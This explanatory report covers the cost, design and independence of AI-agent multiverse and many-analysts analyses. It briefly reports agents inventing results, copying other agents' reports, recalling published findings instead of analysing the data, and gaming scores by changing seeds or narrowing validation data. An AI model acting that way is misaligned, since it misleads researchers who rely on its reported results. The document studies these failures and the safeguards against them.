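The ten papers can't show how common such problems are. Gao and Xiao chose them from a management journal's archive of more than 400 packages of data and code. They picked three while building the system, drew five at random from one year's non-experimental papers, and chose two because they were about information systems. They dropped none after seeing the results, but the first three may have influenced the design of the system that assessed them. Papers whose headline estimates nobody could reproduce were not eligible.

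### A larger sample with rebuilt data

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) applied a similar system to 324 papers about 13 natural experiments. A natural experiment is an event or rule change that affects some firms or people and not others, so researchers can use it somewhat like a randomised trial. The agents estimated 62,409 specifications. On average, 68% had the published sign and 25% were also significant, even at a more lenient threshold of 0.10. For 23% of the claims, no specification met both criteria.

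That 25% reflects failed reproductions as well as analytic flexibility. Gao and Xiao found the original data for only eight papers, and agents rebuilt the other datasets from commercial and public databases. They reproduced just 42% of the main estimates. On average, 41% of specifications supported the claim when the main estimate was reproduced, compared with 14% when it wasn't. The 41% is more informative about analytic choices, but it may be somewhat high for the literature as a whole, because results with large published test statistics were both easier to reproduce and more robust.

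### What the agents cost

| Exercise | Output | Price of model use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Xiao, one published paper | 108 to 243 specifications, with validation and code review | $28 to $96, median $56 | Median of 3.2 hours of agent work |
| Miao and colleagues, one agent | About 100 specifications and one chosen result | $1.68 | About 15 minutes |
| Miao and colleagues, immigration question | More than 6,000 specifications | About $100 | Not reported |
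| Gao and Xiao, 150-agent study | Reports on six hypotheses, each revised twice | $1,558 | About 25 hours |

Miao and colleagues report a cost of $1.68 for an agent's whole session, or less than two cents per specification. Gao and Xiao report a total of $553 for ten published papers, or about 32 cents per specification. Different models account for some of the gap, but Gao and Xiao's figure also includes reproducing each paper, rating the options and reviewing the code. Miao and colleagues' $100 figure is 60 sessions at $1.68, so it doesn't seem to include the AI review that followed.

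The 150-agent study imitated the many-analysts study of financial markets by Menkveld and colleagues, which according to Gao and Xiao took 343 researchers about 27 person-years. If a year of a researcher's time costs $50,000, that is $1.35 million, nearly 900 times the price of the agents. This comparison is somewhat too favorable to the agents, because their price leaves out the time of the people who designed the study and the subscription to the market data, and because the agents tried a narrower range of methods than the human teams. But even if the agents' true cost were ten times higher, the human study would still have cost nearly 90 times as much.

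Rebuilding data takes more work. In the finance study, Gao and Xiao measured a median of 22 hours and 126 million tokens (units of text a model processes) per paper in a sample of runs, with about 88 agents taking part. They don't report the cost in dollars. People had to restart a stage in 91 of the 324 runs, usually after a crash or a usage limit. Gao and Xiao cite a project in which human teams spent an average of 13 working days reproducing an article and checking its robustness, even with the article's data and code.

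Access to data was a bigger obstacle than the price of the agents. Gao and Xiao excluded 228 of the 620 papers they considered for the finance study because the data were restricted, hand-collected or otherwise unavailable to them.

Some branches take longer than a few seconds. For about three-quarters of the finance papers, the validator chose a significance test that refits the model many times on resampled or reshuffled data. A joint test multiplies the work again. Simonsohn and colleagues' test of the hurricane result, with 1,728 specifications and 500 shuffles, needed 864,000 regressions. At one second each, that takes ten days on a single processor, or a few hours on a hundred. Testing a multiverse can therefore require far more computing than estimating it, but a university can still do it for ordinary regressions.

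### What "full" leaves out

None of these multiverses was complete. In the ten-paper study, Gao and Xiao's agents listed between 10 and 28 decisions per paper, but the validator varied only four to eight of them. It had to limit them because the number of specifications grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Twenty-eight decisions with two options each give 2^28 = 268,435,456 combinations, which would take eight and a half years to run at one per second.

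Most decisions have more than two options. The median finance paper had 26 decisions and 215 options. The validator would rate about half of those options valid, or roughly four per decision. If every decision had four valid options, all compatible with one another, there would be 4^26 combinations, about 4.5 quadrillion. A cluster that fitted a million regressions per second would need more than 140 years to run them all. The median multiverse in that study varied six decisions and had 192 specifications.

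In the finance study, the validator kept the paper's own option for 83% of the fixed decisions, so most of the published analysis stayed in place. Gao and Xiao also found that support falls as specifications move away from the published one. Among the claims they could reproduce, the published specification passed their test 81% of the time. The average share that passed was 64% with one decision changed, 57% with two, and 47% with three or more. Varying the remaining 20 decisions might therefore lower support further. The effect could also be small, since the validator tries to leave out the decisions that matter least, but it has to predict which ones those are before seeing any estimates.

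An agent can cover every decision without running every combination by drawing specifications at random, as Simonsohn and colleagues suggest for large multiverses. With 28 two-way decisions, a random sample of 1,000 specifications would include about 500 with each option, enough to estimate the difference in survival between the two options to within about six percentage points. The agent would still have to write and check code for every option and rule out combinations that make no sense. That work grows with the number of options, which is in the hundreds, not with the number of combinations.

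An agent therefore cannot literally meet a requirement for "every reasonable analysis", even when each analysis takes almost no compute. A workable rule would make the agent list every decision it found, identify those it varied, and give the option it used for each of the others. A reader of a 192-row table would then know that it covered six of the 26 decisions.

### Reading and judging

For papers with shared data, the expensive part is now having people judge the options, not running the analyses. At the average price in the ten-paper study, assessing 400 packages from the journal's archive would cost about $22,000. The agents in that study listed an average of 186 options per paper. If a person spent two minutes judging each option, each paper would take about six hours, roughly twice as long as the agents took, and 400 papers would take more than a year of full-time work.

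More agents can do some of the judging, as the code reviews show, but not all of it. When Gao and Xiao reran the system with GPT-5.6 Sol, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. In three of the other four, including Paper H, the two models disagreed about which significance test to use. A second run takes little effort, but someone who understands the research design still has to decide which model was right, or whether both tests are defensible. AI checks also leave errors behind. The finance study ended with 108 serious findings unresolved in 69 papers, and 14 of those findings could change estimates.

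Balaji and colleagues argue for assessing individual options across many analyses instead of giving each script a single pass or fail. This can reduce the number of judgements needed. If four decisions have two options each, a fifth has three and a sixth has four, there are 192 specifications but only 15 options to assess. The reduction is smaller if some options are sound separately but not together.

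The agents can also direct readers to the decisions that matter most. In the finance study, an agent picked the four to six decisions that most threatened each claim and looked up what the authors had written about them. It found nothing on 42% of these decisions, and a reason or check supporting the authors' choice for only 7%. A second model coded a sample of the decisions and found nothing on 34%, compared with the agent's 42% on the same sample, so a person should check the text before accusing anyone of an omission. A referee who can't realistically read 192 regressions can still read what an author says about five decisions.

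## The cost when each branch trains a model

A regression takes seconds, but in machine learning research, changing the data, model or training procedure usually means training a new model, which can take from minutes to months. The outcome also depends on the random seed, so one run per specification may not show whether the change helped.

Suppose an agent is studying a training method and finds ten choices, each with three defensible options that can be combined freely with the others. That gives 3^10 = 59,049 specifications. With five seeds per specification and one hour per run on one GPU, the full multiverse takes 59,049 × 5 = 295,245 GPU-hours. One GPU would need almost 34 years, and a thousand would need about 12 days. Comparing the new method with an old one in every specification would double the GPU-hours.

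Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median rental price in November 2026 at $1.60 an hour for a group of chips from 2020–2023, including the widely used H100, and $5.45 an hour for the newest chips. At $1.60, the example costs about $472,000. Waiting may not lower the cost, because both medians have risen since October 2024, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices.

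The cost of a branch depends more on the length of its training run than on the hourly price of the hardware. In autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for exactly five minutes and keeps the change if the score improves. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha reports that the agent completes about a hundred runs overnight. Willison (2026) quotes figures for a larger job, training a model slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-2, which now takes 3.04 hours on eight H100s. Training GPT-2 itself took a week on 32 of Google's chips in 2019.

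| What each run trains | Price per run | Price of 295,245 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model, five minutes on one GPU | $0.13 | $39,000 |
| The one-hour example | $1.60 | $472,000 |
| GPT-2-grade model, 2026 | $73 | $21.6 million |
| GPT-2, 2019 | $43,000 | $12.7 billion |

The agent adds little to the cost. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) ran loops of 50 to 200 iterations and estimates that three months of a $100 subscription would cover a replication of its Claude Code experiments. Training can be too expensive to repeat. In a checklist answer about error bars, *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) says that its compute budget did not allow repeated full training runs, and that this is common in large-scale agent training.

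### Choices that need little or no retraining

Many choices arise only after a model exists, and an agent can vary those cheaply.

| Choice | What it takes to try another option |
|---|---|
| Metric, test subset, treatment of unanswered questions | Recalculation from saved outputs |
| Prompt, number of worked examples in the prompt | Running the trained model again |
| Fine-tuning data, length of fine-tuning | Retraining from a saved checkpoint |
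| Main training data, architecture, seed | A full training run |

If four of the ten choices in the example concern evaluation, the agent needs to train models only for the 3^6 = 729 combinations of the other six. With five seeds, that is 3,645 runs, or about $5,800. If one of the four evaluation choices is the prompt, the agent tests each model with three prompts and calculates results for the 27 combinations of the other three choices from the saved answers.

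This works only if the choice does not affect training. An agent that uses a metric to decide when to stop training has to retrain to try another metric.

Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study that used machine learning to classify sentences by politicians. The original researchers had tried several models but used only the best-scoring one for their statistical analysis. Linde and colleagues ran the analysis with every model, using different samples of sentences and two ways of analysing the results, which gave 960 combinations. The same trained model can be used in many combinations, so this required training far fewer than 960 models.

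Suppose four of the ten choices affect only the last tenth of training. The agent can train 729 models for 0.9 hours each, save a copy of each partly trained model (a checkpoint), and continue each checkpoint in 81 ways for 0.1 hours. This takes 656 + 5,905 = 6,561 GPU-hours per seed, or 32,805 GPU-hours for five seeds, a ninth of the original total. An agent without that much compute might start every run from one checkpoint. It would then cover 81 specifications, all sharing the same six early choices and anything unusual about that checkpoint.

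### How much the seed matters

*SERA* (2026), a project on coding agents, tested 78 experimental conditions with three seeds each. In one comparison, a setting of 0.95 scored best with two of the seeds, but with the third, 0.92 scored best and 0.95 was 2.2% behind. Improvements in this field are typically 1–3%, so a single seed can change which method looks best.

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) describes a mistake of this kind by its own researchers, who train agents to operate a computer screen. After one run scored close to zero out of 14 on a clicking task, they concluded that they had found a limit of the method. Five seeds then gave success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. By contrast, the agents almost always recognised when a task was finished, with every seed.

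Seeds matter much less in some settings. In *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026), which covers 918 experiments, the variation between three seeds was negligible compared with the differences between models. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) found an intermediate case, in which the standard deviation across seeds was about half that across hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step).

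A fixed number of seeds will therefore be too many for some projects and too few for others. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) measures the seed noise before it counts any change as an improvement. It tries a change with one seed, adds another if the result is inconclusive, and re-runs its best result on fresh seeds. Re-running is especially useful after a long search. If an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, the best of them will on average look about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical run. Fresh runs remove that advantage because they weren't used to choose the change.

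Changing only the seed for the model's initial state can still understate how much results vary. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, trained models on five tasks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Redrawing the training and test data caused the most variance. Changing the initial state generally caused less than half as much, about the same as repeating the hyperparameter search.

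Runs that share a data split and hyperparameters give correlated results, so averaging them adds little information, as with overlapping specifications. If every pair of runs has a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred runs is slightly less precise than the average of two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar limit in practice on the task where varying the initial state helped most. Averaging any number of such runs was about as precise as averaging two fully independent repetitions, each with its own hyperparameter search.

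A hundred of those full repetitions took 1,070 hours. Tuning the hyperparameters once and then varying everything else took 21 hours, 51 times less, and gave an average as reliable as one from 2 to 100 full repetitions, depending on the task. An agent that plans to run five seeds should therefore change the data split and the order of the examples along with the seed, which makes the average more reliable without adding training runs.

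Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated how often different rules pick the better method. Comparing single runs gave false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. Their own rule tests whether one method beats the other in enough paired runs, with a 75% win rate as the benchmark for a meaningful difference. With 50 pairs, it gave false positives about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of real improvements.

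### Seeds or new implementations

When an agent tests an idea, it also writes the code, and the same idea can be coded in many ways. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) kept the written description of each idea for improving a classifier unchanged and had agents implement it repeatedly. They selected the best-performing program from one set and compared it with 12 new implementations of the same idea.

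With agents limited to a few model calls, the winning programs beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 percentage points, and new implementations of the same ideas beat it by 0.10. With agents that could edit more freely, the gains were 0.80 and 0.35. A winning program's score therefore overstated the value of the idea behind it. But most of the gap came from a few of the 18 datasets, and on the median dataset it was about 0.03 points or less. The result is a good reason to test new implementations, but we can't tell from it how large the gap will be elsewhere.

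Ning and colleagues also worked out when to pay for more seeds. With J programs and K seeds for each, the variance of an idea's average score is

σ_M²/J + σ_R²/(JK)

where σ_M² is the variance between programs and σ_R² the variance between seeds. Another program reduces both terms, while another seed reduces only the second. On a fixed budget, two seeds per program beat one only if writing a program costs more than 2σ_M²/σ_R² times as much as a training run. In their data, that threshold was about 13 for the limited agents and 9.5 for the freer ones, so one seed per program was usually best. But at least 69% of the programs scored exactly the same with all three seeds. A neural network with noisier training would need more.

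The same calculation applies to specifications. Running 1,000 specifications with one seed each gives a better estimate of the average effect than running 200 with five seeds each. But the agent has to run a specification with several seeds to judge that particular one. With only one run per specification, noise also moves the share of specifications in which the new method wins towards 50%.

### Reporting the search

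Most machine learning papers compare models after a search for good hyperparameters, and a longer search tends to find a better score. Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the score that a reader should expect for each search budget. If a researcher tries settings at random, the expected best score after n trials is

Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

where V is the score of one trial and the sum runs over the observed scores v. Suppose that five trials give accuracies of 70, 72, 74, 76 and 80. The expected score is 74.4 for one trial and 76.3 for the best of two. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimator is biased and tends to come out low. In the example, it allows the same trial to count twice. Averaging the better score over all ten pairs of different trials gives 76.8.

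The number of tuning trials can change which model looks better. Dodge and colleagues compared two text classifiers and found that logistic regression, a simple method, was expected to do better with fewer than ten trials, and a neural network with more. They also estimated that matching the published score of one question-answering model would take 18 days of random search on a GPU. The paper that published the score did not report how much tuning was done.

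Reporting the trials used to choose a model's settings requires no additional training, because those trials have already been run. Yet of 50 papers sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference, only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the range of settings searched.

The formula assumes independent random trials, but a research agent chooses each trial after seeing the earlier ones. The specialist agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) ran 1,197 trials for their main results and shared what they learned as they worked. For such a search, an agent can report the number of trials, the computing time and the best score after each trial. Measuring how much the best score depended on luck would require repeating the whole search.

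Papers on research agents have since tried to control the search as well as describe it. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) warns that a loop with a single score can raise it by changing seeds or narrowing the validation data. Its system records each experiment's prediction and outcome on a card that nobody can alter afterwards. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) argues that the low-compute score that guides the search should be separate from a final test whose results never feed back into it. Both address a weakness reported in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested three agents in 13 areas of computer science and ranked experimental rigour as their worst problem, including failure to report experiments faithfully.

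### Random samples and factorial designs

An agent that can't train every specification can train a random sample of them. If 30% of the 59,049 specifications favour the new method, a sample of 200 will estimate that share to within about six percentage points 95% of the time. Training each sampled specification with five seeds takes 1,000 GPU-hours in total and costs $1,600.

The sample is less informative about individual choices. Each option appears in about 67 of the 200 specifications, so the difference between two options is uncertain by about 15 points either way. Rare combinations may not appear. A combination of four particular options occurs in one specification in 81, so a sample of 200 has an 8% chance of missing it. With six particular options, the chance is 76%, so the report will probably omit a bad failure that occurs only under that combination.

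A fractional factorial design is a subset of the specifications in which every option appears equally often and in balanced combinations with the others. A standard design covers ten choices of three options each in 27 specifications. With five seeds per specification, that makes 135 runs and costs about $216. The results show the separate effect of each choice, assuming that the choices do not interact.

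A smaller example shows what happens when that assumption is wrong. Suppose that accuracy is 90% when the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per training step) are both low or both high, and 86% otherwise. Rotating the training images makes no difference. An agent tests half of the eight combinations:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Rotated images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
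| Low | Low | Yes | 90% |
| High | High | Yes | 90% |
| Low | High | No | 86% |
| High | Low | No | 86% |

The agent would conclude that rotation adds four points and that the other two choices don't matter, and it would be wrong about all three. For the ten choices, a design with 243 specifications can separate pairwise interactions from individual effects if interactions among three or more choices are negligible. With five seeds each, that takes 1,215 runs and costs about $1,900, still less than half a percent of the full bill.

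### The machine learning multiverse

*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman et al., 2022) brought multiverse analysis to machine learning and used a surrogate model to reduce the amount of training. The surrogate, a Gaussian process, predicts results for untrained specifications from the results of trained ones. It assumes that similar settings give similar results and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.

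For example, suppose that the difference between two methods has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point before any training. A noise-free run at one learning rate then puts the new method ahead by two points. If the result at a nearby learning rate has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, the surrogate predicts a lead of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points there, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. At a distant learning rate with a correlation of 0.1, it predicts a lead of 0.2 points with a standard deviation of almost one, so the run provides very little information about the result there.

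The procedure has four steps:

1. Train models at a set of points spread evenly over the possible settings.
2. Fit the surrogate to the results.
3. Train the next batch where it will most reduce the surrogate's total uncertainty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the data clearly show whether the choices interact.

Step 3 differs from ordinary tuning, which concentrates its runs where the score looks highest. Bell and colleagues compared the two on a small classifier with two settings. Tuning found what looked like one good region, whereas exploration with the same number of runs showed that the region was part of a long plateau. A research agent whose loop keeps only improvements searches the way tuning does, so even a complete log of its runs can be a poor basis for predicting the rest of the multiverse.

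Bell and colleagues' first case study examined a dispute over two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Earlier researchers had claimed that plain gradient descent with momentum beats Adam, and others had found settings where the advantage disappeared. The team tested 96 combinations of the learning rate and a minor Adam setting called ε. Gradient descent performed better over a wide middle range of learning rates, and Adam performed better at the extremes, though the evidence was weaker at the high end. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the performance difference, and ε explained almost none. Testing many combinations showed when each claim holds, which a single counterexample can't do.

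In the second, they asked whether training with large batches makes models worse on new data. They varied the learning rate, batch size, model and dataset over 224 trials. Nine failed and 115 did not fit their training data well enough, which left 100. On two of the three datasets, larger batches did not reduce accuracy as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. On the third, no model learned anything useful.

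Alone, the learning rate explained 3% of the variation and the batch size 2%, but with interactions included they explained 19% and 15%. A 27-specification design could easily have missed this. However, the evidence for the interaction was weak, even though the procedure calls for sampling until the answer is conclusive. The data favoured an interaction by only 1.7 to 1, or 2.9 to 1 without the failed dataset.

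The whole project used 1,138 GPU-hours and cost about $775. That is cheap, but the project covered at most four choices at a time, ran each point once, and assumed the same noise everywhere. A surrogate can also miss a sudden change, such as training collapsing at a particular setting, if no run falls near it.

*Rehearse* (2026) uses an agent in a similar role, to predict which proposed change will do best before training any of them. Over 4,000 training runs, this led to better final results for the same number of runs. Late in the search, though, agents made predictions about as often as before, but more of them were wrong. Predictions are therefore useful for deciding what to train next, but a report should label them as predictions, not results.

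### Small models as proxies

An agent can also run the multiverse on a small model and assume the ranking of the options holds for a large one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data generally had similar effects on models whose training compute differed by a factor of 175, but predictions from the small model could fail when it was much smaller than the large one.

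The small model's learning rate also affects how closely its ranking of datasets matches a large model's. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which drew on more than 20,000 training runs, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.75 means that the small models put about 22% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12% at 0.92. The choice of metric also affects the ranking. *DataDecide* (2025) found that for most small models, the probability assigned to the correct answer predicted which dataset was better at least as well as accuracy did.

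These results concern training data, and other choices may transfer differently. Fortune (2026) reported that 20 changes found by autoresearch made a larger model train 11% faster. This shows that the changes worked in combination, but not that each one helped or that their ranking held. The larger model was still fairly small.

### What a rule could ask for

A reporting requirement for machine learning agents should depend on what a run costs. Every agent can list its choices and submit its search log with the total computing time, since neither requires training. Beyond that, the following would be reasonable:

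| Cost of one run | What to report |
|---|---|
| No new training | Every combination of metrics, prompts and test subsets |
| Less than a dollar | A random sample of several hundred specifications, each with a new seed and data split, and the main result on at least five fresh seeds |
| A few dollars | A sample of 200 or a factorial design, and the main result on five fresh seeds |
| Tens to thousands of dollars | The main result on at least three seeds, one alternative for each of the most disputed choices, and small-model results for the rest |
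| Too much to repeat | All the evaluation choices, small-model results, and a statement that the variation between seeds is unknown |

The number of extra runs required should also depend on the size of the search. An agent that has already trained 1,000 models to find a good result can't plausibly claim that it lacks the compute for 20 more. A journal could ask for additional runs equal to, say, 10% of the search. For the specialist agents' 1,197 trials, that would be about 120 runs, enough for the 27-specification design with four seeds. A small laboratory that trained ten models would need one more run, which it should use to repeat its main result with a new seed.

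## Whether many AI agents count as independent analysts

An agent can fit regressions so cheaply that a researcher could replace the human teams in a many-analysts study with hundreds of agents. Agreement among human teams is informative because each team chose its methods separately, based on its own training and experience. Copies of one model learned from the same text, so they may all make the same choices or mistakes. Whether they can replace human teams depends on how much their choices differ and on which choices differ.

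### Nearly 5,000 runs on three questions

Bertran and colleagues gave each agent a dataset, a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, and let it decide the rest. They used three hypotheses:

- Referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.
- AI assistance makes programmers slower. The data come from a trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities.
- People who watch more television news hold policy views that match their ideology more closely.

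The study used two Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, each with five personas. One persona was neutral, one expected the hypothesis to be false, one expected it to be true, and two had instructions to look for support for it. The more extreme of those two instructions was to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by any means.

The AI auditor passed 67% of the runs overall. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs for each of the first three personas, but 53% and 57% for the two personas that searched for support. Bertran and colleagues had added the auditor after trial runs in which some agents invented results and others recalled the published red-card findings instead of analysing the data.

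The agents disagreed even when the estimand was fixed. For the television news hypothesis, the estimates that passed the audit ranged from negative to positive. Agents with the most extreme persona declared it supported 34 percentage points more often than agents with the sceptical persona. For the programming trial, the gap was 66 points. The audit narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them.

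The result of a vote among agents therefore depends on who chooses the agents. With a gap of 66 points, switching a tenth of the agents from the sceptical persona to the most extreme one raises overall support by 6.6 points. The organiser of a human study can also influence the result through recruitment, but has to find people who already hold the desired views.

Bertran and colleagues leave open how far the agents' methods overlap with those of human analysts. They warn that models may share blind spots from their training data.

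### 150 agents and one stock fund

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, adapted the financial-markets study that Menkveld and colleagues ran with 164 human teams. They gave 150 Claude Code agents (100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6) ten years of trades and quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The agents had to estimate how much six features of the market changed per year.

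Each agent worked in a sealed environment. In trial runs without this isolation, agents found other agents' reports and copied from them.

The table shows the interquartile range of the estimates (the width of their middle half) and the fork that best explains the differences, both from Gao and Xiao's later write-up.

| Feature | Interquartile range (points per year) | Most important fork | Variance it explains |
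|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | Logarithms or levels | 88% |
| Realised spread | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Logarithms or levels | 21% |
| Price impact | 10.34 | Which measure | 62% |

Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it grew by about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that volume fell by about 4.6% a year. All 150 estimates were statistically significant. Both groups can be right because they estimated different quantities, and dollar volume also rises when the fund's price does. On three of the six features, however, no single analytic choice explains more than 21% of the variance in the estimates.

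Agents running the same model tended to choose the same methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which measures how well past returns predict later ones. All the Opus agents used a variance ratio, which compares price movements over short and long periods. The two models' estimates differed significantly on all six features.

As a check, Gao and Xiao ran 35 Codex agents on the same task. The median change in the quoted spread was the same to one decimal place (−6.2% a year), and the median change in volatility was similar (+2.9% against +3.1%). But 34 of the 35 agents measured volume in shares, and the interquartile range for volume fell from 10.69 to 1.69 points. Someone who ran only Codex would see near-agreement on volume, even though the question was just as ambiguous.

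### AI peer review and imitation

Gao and Xiao next gave every agent written reviews of its report from one Sonnet and one Opus reviewer. In response, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the interquartile range changed by less than 11% on every feature. On volume, 41% of agents moved towards the median and 40% away from it.

The agents then read the five reports with the highest review scores and could revise once more. Among agents using the same kind of measure, the range fell by 80% to 99% where the estimates converged. Much of this was copying; for example, 62 of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio used in the top-rated reports. For volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. It is hard to see an analytical reason for both moves. The switching also changed the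 mix of measures, so the overall range grew on some features.

Donovan (2026) notes that the interquartile range among the human teams fell by 47% over four stages of feedback. Those teams had also seen highly rated papers, so some of their convergence may have been imitation. Gao and Xiao tested only one round of AI review with simple prompts, and a more elaborate procedure might work better. But agents that have read each other's reports are less independent, so their later agreement is weak evidence that they have found the right method.

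### GPT-5.2 on the human teams' task

The SPY study used different data from the human study. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, made a closer comparison by giving GPT-5.2 the same instructions, hypotheses and description of the data that the 164 human teams had received. Menkveld (2026) reports 158 AI estimates for each trend. The exchange that owns the data prohibited sharing it with a language model, so GPT-5.2 wrote code without seeing any trades. A local computer ran the code, and the model revised the code only if it failed or left results missing.

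Their comparison of the choices for market efficiency shows how uniform the model was.

| Choice | Human teams | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a trend line | 36% | 100% |
| Average the relative changes | 58% | 0% |
| Analyse daily values | 32% | 1% |
| Remove or cap outliers | 34% | 0% |
| Drop the opening and closing periods | 24% | 0% |

All of Gao and Xiao's agents had also fitted trend lines. The wording of their instructions may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because most of the human teams did something else with the same instructions. Writing code without seeing the data can't fully explain it either, since the Claude agents could inspect their data. Earlier OpenAI models also chose paths similar to GPT-5.2's.

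Huang and colleagues conclude that the agents' estimates vary much less than the human teams' estimates. This is clearest when they replace each reported estimate with the one from the matching path in a common multiverse, which removes any variation that the listed forks don't cover. In the reported estimates, the agents' interquartile range was smaller on three of the six hypotheses, equal on one and larger on two. For the clients' share of trading volume, the range was 0.1 points for the agents and 1.2 for the human teams, but for the share of client trades made through market orders, it was 4.1 for the agents and 0.8 for the human teams.

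Some of the variety among human analysts was also undesirable, because averaging daily relative changes and scaling the result up to a year can introduce a large bias. In Huang and colleagues' regressions for market efficiency, using daily values lowered the first quartile of the estimates by about 1,560 percentage points and barely moved the third quartile. The agents avoided that problem. Huang and colleagues call departures from human practice "AI errors", but they describe this one as benevolent and do not claim that the human choice is always right.

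A narrower range of methods could therefore be an improvement or a loss, depending on which methods are missing. Donovan points out that open-ended research has no agreed target to judge this against. He suggests choosing a correct answer for the human teams' task and then testing which prompts, critics and feedback bring agents closer to it.

### Agents that ran more specifications than people

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They asked whether immigration reduces support for social policy, using the data from the study of 73 human teams. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 20 times each, and the agents designed and carried out an analysis in each run. They compared these analyses with those of 20 randomly drawn human teams and concluded that Codex matched the teams' methodological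 diversity and Claude Code exceeded it.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications from 20 teams or runs | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Median similarity of two specifications | About 0.45 | About 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Largest group of identical specifications | 3 | 18 | 17 |
| Included Eastern Europe | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Used a multilevel model for countries and years | 25% | 5% | 0% |

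The similarity score divides the number of choices two specifications share by the number that appear in either, so 1 means identical. Alizadeh and colleagues calculated it over 174 possible choices. Codex matched the human teams in how many specifications it ran, but two Codex specifications are much more alike than two human ones. The claim is stronger for Claude Code, which ran three times as many specifications that were typically about as similar to each other as the human ones.

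Part of the conflict with the market studies comes from counting different things. Gao and Xiao, and Huang and colleagues, compare one estimate per agent for each hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues count every specification, including an agent's robustness checks on its own preferred analysis. An agent that runs 50 variations adds 50 useful specifications to a multiverse, but they all come from one reading of the question, so they don't make the agent equivalent to 50 analysts.

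The tasks differ too. A trend line is an obvious way to estimate a yearly change, whereas analysts of the immigration data can choose among several survey questions, many countries and two main ways of measuring immigration. The agents in the immigration study also used newer models at high effort settings and could search the web. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

The results are compatible in one respect, because agents can vary a lot on some analytic choices and very little on others. On immigration, the choice of countries was a major source of disagreement among the human teams, but both agents mostly kept to a narrower set of countries than the teams did, which a count of specifications would not reveal.

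### The effective number of analysts

How much a crowd's average gains from its size depends on how similar its members' errors are. Suppose that n analysts make errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. As with overlapping specifications, averaging removes only part of the error. The crowd's average is as precise as that of a smaller number of independent analysts, which is

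n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 150 agents with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 150 / 75.5, or about two. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Correlation between two agents' errors | 10 agents | 150 agents | 1,500 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 60 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These errors come from the analysts' choices. Everyone who uses the dataset shares its sampling error, so adding analysts does not reduce it.

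A reader cannot estimate r from the spread of the agents' answers to one question. Suppose each agent's error has a standard deviation of 2 points and r is 0.5. Half of the variance then comes from an error common to all the agents, and half from errors specific to each agent. The common error moves every answer by the same amount, so the spread reflects only the individual errors, which have a standard deviation of 1.41 points. Treating the 150 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.41/√150, or about 0.12. The true standard error of the average is 1.42, about 12 times as large.

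To estimate r, a researcher would need to give the agents many questions with known answers and check how often they err in the same direction. The value 0.5 is only an illustration, and r could be higher or lower for real agents. Human analysts' errors are also correlated, since many learned from the same textbooks.

The formula describes averages, but a large crowd of agents is more useful when the aim is to discover which methods exist. If an agent has a 5% chance of choosing a method, at least one of 150 separate runs will almost certainly choose it. If the chance is 2%, there is about a 5% chance that all 150 runs will miss it. If the model has no chance of choosing a method, adding runs will not reveal it. After the pilot, Gao and Xiao had a single agent list the forks, because the crowd had mostly found the same ones.

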